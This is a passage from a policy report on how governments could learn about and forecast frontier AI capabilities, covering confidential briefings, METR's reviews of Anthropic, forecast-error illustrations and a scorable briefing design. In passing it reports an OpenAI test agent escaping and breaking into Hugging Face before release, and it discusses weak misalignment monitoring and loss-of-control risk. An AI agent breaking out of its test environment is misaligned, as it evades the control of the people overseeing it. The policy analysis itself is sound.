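The New York Times reported that the agency had also asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings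 and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks.

An upgrade can be urgent even without an immediate threat, because replacing encryption throughout government and industry takes years and officials need to start long before anyone can exploit a weakness. Confidential disclosure suits this sort of warning best. The warning concerned a narrow technical question, the companies knew something outsiders did not, and the agency they told could influence the remedy. The exchange of data between phone companies and aviation regulators over aircraft altimeters worked for much the same reasons.

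However, the agency has a reason to keep any new methods of attack that it learns about to itself, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a leading cryptographer, accepted the need for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, but opposed slowing the research because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

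The companies chose to tell the government. The 30-day window would not have helped, because it opens when a developer is about to share a model, and these findings came from research. The executive order did tell agencies to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, but a weakness in the mathematics of a code is a different problem from a bug in a program.

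### What no channel covers

The June order's threshold depends on cyber ability alone. A model that made a similar leap in biology or AI research would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI's agreements allow broader tests, but each company can decide what to offer and when.

The escape of OpenAI's test agent revealed another gap, because the harm occurred before release. A government that first sees a model a few weeks before launch misses the period when the developer trains it, tests it and uses it in-house. California's summaries cover part of that period, but only for catastrophic risks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a framework from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further and make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

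The August framework did not cover open models, which anyone can download and modify, though The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering whether to include them. The omission matters because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. American agencies are also unlikely to get early access to Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open ones.

The largest gap in what governments learn concerns future models. A developer knows how much computing power it has reserved for its next training run, how its partly trained models are performing and what its staff expect of the finished one. An American company can discuss a model under development with officials, but no rule requires it to do so, or to estimate when any ability will emerge or how likely it is to do so. By contrast, a drug company that tells the European Medicines Agency about a planned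 application has to name the month in which it will apply.

The EU's computing notice comes closest to a compulsory disclosure of training plans. To forecast a model's abilities from the computing figure, the Commission's staff would have to use the same trend lines as everyone else.

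## Would confidential briefings improve government forecasts of AI capabilities?

Developers could fill much of this gap by telling officials in confidence what they expect their next models to do. No government has published a test of whether such briefings make its forecasts more accurate. The evidence is indirect and concerns what developers know, how quickly that knowledge goes out of date, and how candidly they have reported it so far.

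### What developers know and how far ahead it helps

A developer has at least four kinds of information that outside forecasters lack. Nobody has measured how long each stays useful, so the horizons in this table are rough judgements.

| What the developer knows | What it tells a forecaster | How far ahead it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Its unreleased models | What will probably be on sale soon | Weeks to a few months |
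| Internal test scores, including those of half-trained models | Which abilities are improving fastest | A few months |
| Training plans: computing power, methods, dates | How strong the next generation may be | Six months to a year or more |
| How much AI speeds up its own research | Whether the trend itself is changing | A year or more, if the estimate is right |

An unreleased model can be only slightly better than what outsiders already know about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal system, Model 2. In July the company considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, but better in some areas and worse in others. Knowing about Model 2 would hardly have changed a forecast of general AI capabilities, though it might have changed a forecast for one of the areas where Model 2 was better.

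Training methods can matter much more. A forecaster who knew in the summer of 2024 that OpenAI was about to release reasoning models would have had good reason to expect Epoch's index to depart from its earlier trend, but could not have predicted how much faster it would rise.

Companies' plans also change. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2026 that they were slowing some of their training to improve safety. Any end-of-year forecast based on their June plans would have needed to be redone. Drug companies' letters of intent also go out of date when their plans change.

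### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose officials want to forecast the best score on a capability index like Epoch's, which rises by about 14 points a year. Their forecast can be wrong for two reasons. They don't know how good today's best unreleased model is, and they don't know how fast models will improve from here. Let the first uncertainty have a standard deviation of 4 points. Let the second have a standard deviation of 8 points over one year, with its variance growing in proportion to time. If the two are independent, the standard error of a forecast *t* years ahead is

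$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{4^2+8^2\,t}$$

Suppose a briefing describes the unreleased models so well that the uncertainty about them falls from 4 to 1. The standard error of a forecast three months ahead then drops from $\sqrt{16+16}=5.7$ to $\sqrt{1+16}=4.1$, but two years ahead it drops only from $\sqrt{16+128}=12.0$ to $\sqrt{1+128}=11.4$.

The three-month gain of 1.5 points equals about six weeks of progress on the index. The two-year gain equals less than three weeks, too little for a minister to notice.

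These figures assume an honest briefing. If the developer misstates its results by 4 points in either direction, and officials believe it, the typical three-month error becomes $\sqrt{17+4^2}=5.7$, which is no better than having no briefing. At every horizon, a misstatement of more than $\sqrt{16-1}$, or about 3.9 points, makes the briefing worse than no briefing. Officials can correct for a company that always understates by 4 points once they notice the habit, but not for one that understates in some quarters and exaggerates in others.

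Disclosing training plans changes the result because the plans reduce uncertainty about later progress. Suppose they cut the uncertainty about progress over the coming year from 8 points to 6 but provide no information about the year after.

| Forecast horizon | Public information only | Told about unreleased models | Told about training plans as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
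| 1 year | 8.9 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 years | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Knowing about unreleased models cuts the error in one-year forecasts by a tenth, and adding companies' training plans cuts it by about a third. Officials who want to forecast next year's capabilities should therefore ask mainly about the next training run, the subject companies are most reluctant to discuss.

The invented numbers may overstate the value of briefings. Epoch's 90% range for mid-November 2026, based on models released up to June, was just under 10 points wide. This implies a standard error of about 3 points, roughly half the illustration's figure for the same horizon. If Epoch's range is right, a briefing has less uncertainty to remove. But the range comes from a trend line, so it assumes that the trend will continue, and briefings are most useful when a trend breaks.

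An index also doesn't show the abilities that worry governments most, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into a hardened network. A company that tests for these abilities before release would know about them, so a briefing could improve forecasts of them by far more than the table suggests.

### How candid developers have been

Anthropic's reports allow the most direct comparison between what a developer has told the public and what it has told an outsider in confidence. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than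 too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the speed-up was 1.3 or 1.97.

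Private details can also make an outsider less confident in a company. In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

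The review shows that a careful reader with the confidential version can reach a different view from one with only the public version. But it covered present risk, not future abilities, so it doesn't show that confidential material improves forecasts.

A briefing can also be less informative than a test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing the results. The error was small, but an official who had heard only the summary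 would not have found it.

METR later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, between August and October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

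The estimate depends heavily on the method. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, METR got 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

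If an index had been rising by 14 points a year, growth 1.4 times as fast would add about 6 extra points over the next year, and growth 1.9 times as fast would add about 13. Both are larger than the 4 points of uncertainty about unreleased models in the illustration. But the full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times would add anywhere from 1 to 27 extra points, so the size of the speedup was still largely unknown after eleven weeks inside the company.

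Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Public scores can reveal much of a change in pace but not its cause. The cause matters for a forecast because acceleration from AI assistance may continue, while acceleration from a one-off increase in spending may not.

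METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made its conclusions public, but it discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. If the people who built the models don't know how fast they are improving, even a candid briefing will pass on their uncertainty.

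A company and an outside reviewer can also disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who had asked Anthropic only whether the threshold had been crossed might have been reassured.

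OpenAI has made the public predictions that are easiest to check. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal, which it had announced eleven months earlier, a long lead time for AI. But OpenAI decided what counted as an intern, and a goal is partly a plan, which a company can meet by assigning more people to the work.

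OpenAI's later figures make the label "intern" easier to interpret. In November it reported that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so these percentages depend on their habits as well as on the models, but officials would still learn more from receiving such figures confidentially every month than from the label alone.

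OpenAI had mixed motives for publishing its September account of faster research. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the account came out as the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory rules. A firm would stress the speed of progress whether it wanted to impress investors or get regulators to act.

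Google DeepMind seemed to change its account of AI's role in its research within weeks. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. The company credited the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. On 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

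The two statements need not contradict each other. AI can speed up many steps without speeding up the whole process if people remain the bottleneck between steps. About 88% of the lab's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own. But an official who had heard only the October version would have forecast slower progress than one who had heard only the November version. "Significant" and "major" are too vague to settle which official was right, so officials should ask for a number and its definition in a briefing.

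### The case for asking developers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that developers hold safety-critical information that governments need to write well-targeted rules. They want companies to report it to officials, other developers and civil society. Their argument is about managing risk, but it applies to forecasting too, since officials can't anticipate a problem if only company employees have seen signs of it.

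Akash Wasil and colleagues have proposed semi-structured interviews with AI developers, which combine prepared questions with follow-ups. Interviews would suit this subject because the important fact may be one that no form covers. An interviewer can also ask several people the same question separately. If one engineer expects a model to find software flaws unaided within six months and another expects it to take two years, their disagreement is useful information that a company's official statement would leave out.

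In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In November he outlined legislation that would add compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training.

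The November plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Even if their forecasts were no better, officials would have time to react because they could study the stronger model before its successor existed. A compulsory wait partly replaces a forecast, just as a fixed assessment period means a medicines agency doesn't have to guess how long it will have.

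There is some evidence that inside information changes outsiders' forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR's report on Anthropic led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, despite the redactions. It will take a year or more to tell whether their new forecasts are better. People can also overreact to a striking report, especially when they can't see the evidence behind it.

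### Objections and how far a government can meet them

Officials who depend on companies for information may come to see things as the companies do. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had made a broader complaint, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

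METR's ties have not stopped it from publicly contradicting Anthropic about the adequacy of its evidence, its warning threshold and its monitoring. That is some reassurance about METR, but it doesn't show that a future evaluator would be as independent. Government officials could have what METR lacks, a legal right to stay and to demand records, as bank examiners do. But legal authority doesn't guarantee independence, since American examiners were unusually generous to banks during the financial crisis. Scoring officials' forecasts against outcomes would help, because those who have absorbed a company's optimism will be too optimistic on average, and this will show up in their record.

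Another worry is that confidential briefings would add to governments' reliance on opaque judgement. Cotra argues that safety standards can't rest on such judgement, and that the science of loss-of-control risk is immature, with no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for forecasts than for verdicts about safety. Outsiders can't check a secret finding that a model is safe, but if a government forecasts that a model will reach a certain score by June, they can check the result in June without seeing the information behind the forecast.

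Governments can also sometimes learn in private what companies will never publish. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence because the evidence could help competitors, which is no reason to withhold it from officials who will not pass it on. Governments then have to let their own forecasters see what they learn, which the Federal Reserve did not do with its bank ratings.

Companies may slant what they say, and not always in the same direction. One that is raising money, hiring or selling wants to seem ahead, while one that fears restrictions wants its models to seem ordinary. The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave every developer a reason to be careful. The drug companies' errors were mostly dates that were too early, so officials could correct for them. Anthropic's public wording leaned towards the low end of its private estimate, while Google DeepMind gave a cautious account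 in a safety report and a bolder one in a newspaper interview. Officials therefore can't correct AI companies' claims by a fixed amount. Testing can catch slanted claims about existing models, but officials can check claims about future models only by waiting.

Another difficulty is that very few firms are at the frontier, so their errors don't average out as they would across hundreds of medicines. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a public intelligence index, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash range, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A briefing from Google in August could have greatly improved a forecast of Google's next score, but it would have barely changed a forecast of the best score anywhere, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already reached 53. To forecast the frontier, officials need briefings from every company that might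 hold the lead, which is feasible because there are so few.

Confidential briefings will mostly leave out foreign developers. American officials can't expect them from Chinese companies, and British officials can no longer count on seeing American models first. China's best open models have been some months behind the leading American ones, so if the lag is fairly steady, better information about American models would also improve forecasts of Chinese ones. Those forecasts would fail if a Chinese company overtook the leaders, which is the case a government would most want to foresee.

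### How AI differs from medicines, banks and telecoms

| | Medicines | Banks | Telecoms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible path to the event | Registered trials, then an application | Quarterly accounts and regular examinations | Standards, spectrum licences, trial permits | None that a company must follow |
| Usual time between early signs and the event | Years | Months to years | Years | Weeks to months |
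| What the firm knows best | When it plans to apply | The state of its loans | Its network and equipment | Its unreleased models and training plans |
| What the firm doesn't know | Regulators' questions, rivals' dates, doctors' choices | Whether depositors will run | How customers will use the service | Rivals' progress and some of its own model's abilities |
| How an official can check | Trial data | On-site examination | Measurements of signals and traffic | Testing, if the company allows it |

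New medicines are easy to notice because they go through trials and applications, but AI has no equivalent. An official may therefore be unaware of a model under development without having overlooked anything, and a briefing may be the only way to hear about it. Noticing new products is the easiest part of scanning for medicines, but in AI it is a reason to ask developers for briefings.

AI models also have a much faster release cycle. Google launched four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, between 13 October and 18 November 2026, while METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. The European Medicines Agency's seven months' notice would span more than one generation of models. A bank rating outperforms a model using public accounts for about two quarters, and information about an AI model probably goes out of date sooner, so a yearly briefing would be nearly useless for much of the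 year.

Developers may also discover a model's ability only after training. A drug company tests a compound against a named disease, but a general-purpose model can do thousands of things, and its makers test only some of them. Anthropic's August report lists as one of its limitations that important abilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI had not foreseen its test agent's break-in at Hugging Face, so it could hardly have briefed anyone beforehand.

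Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If a developer has no test hard enough to show how its new model differs from the last one, it has less to tell officials, however frank it is.

Some lessons from these cases apply to AI. Officials should combine confidential information with public data, as with bank ratings, and ask narrow technical questions, as in the altimeter dispute. AI developers are likely to be useful for predicting how their own next model will perform in a specified test but, like drug companies, much less useful for predicting who will use the product and what will change as a result.

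### A design that officials could score

Most existing channels give officials a model or a document. To find out whether briefings improve forecasts, officials need to record their forecasts before and after each one. One workable design has six steps.

1. Officials choose about twenty questions with clear criteria and a deadline. One might be whether any model will take over a particular hardened test network by 30 June. Others might concern the best score on an index, the longest software task that a model can finish half the time, or the number of security incidents that developers report.
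2. Before any briefing, a small team gives a probability or a range for each, using only public information. They seal and date the answers. This is the public baseline.
3. Every leading developer answers the same questions separately, in confidence, with its own probabilities at three, six and twelve months. It also says what would change its mind, such as a delay to a training run.
4. The same team revises its forecasts after the briefings and seals the new version.
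5. Government testers examine each model when it is ready and compare the results with what its developer predicted.
6. People outside the forecasting team score all three sets of answers after each deadline, and publish the scores but not the confidential material.

For yes-or-no questions, the team could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose officials put the chance that a model will take over the network at 20% before the briefings and 70% afterwards. If a model does, their score improves from $(0.2-1)^2=0.64$ to $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$. If none does, it worsens from 0.04 to 0.49. Over many questions, the average difference between the two scores measures how much the briefings improved the forecasts.

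Testing whether briefings help would take many forecasts. With the numbers in the illustration, a three-month forecast has an average squared error of 32 without a briefing and 17 with one. That improvement is large, but single results are so noisy that it would take about 26 independent forecasts before the average gain was twice its standard error. Officials who forecast a single index four times a year would need more than six years. Asking twenty questions every quarter would not produce twenty independent forecasts, because one general jump in ability would decide many of them at once, as it did in the 2022 tournament. Choosing questions about unrelated abilities and asking separately about each company would help, but a fair first verdict would still take perhaps two years.

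Officials should let AI developers revise their predictions for free. The European Medicines Agency charges a fee for moving an application date, which can discourage companies from reporting changes. AI developers' plans will change often, and a forecast corrected in week three is more useful than an outdated one. To reward early corrections, the score should be averaged over every day until the deadline, so that a company that is right for eleven of twelve weeks does better than one that is right only in the last week.

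Briefers also need to know who will use their answers. If a high probability on a cyber question leads directly to export controls, developers will learn to give low ones. The forecasting team could keep individual answers from the officials who impose controls and pass on only its combined forecast, except when a company reports an immediate danger. This protects candour, but the officials with the power to act would know less about which company to watch. Compulsory testing before release would partly make up for this by giving them evidence about each model that did not come from its developer's predictions.

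The team should leave questions about economic and social effects to other sources, or at least score them separately. Mixing them with questions about AI capabilities would make briefings look less useful for forecasting capabilities than they are, and might lead officials to trust companies on subjects where the companies know little more than anyone else.

None of this requires a new law. Companies already talk to the American task force, and before the next conversation a few officials could spend an afternoon writing and sealing their first forecasts based on public information.
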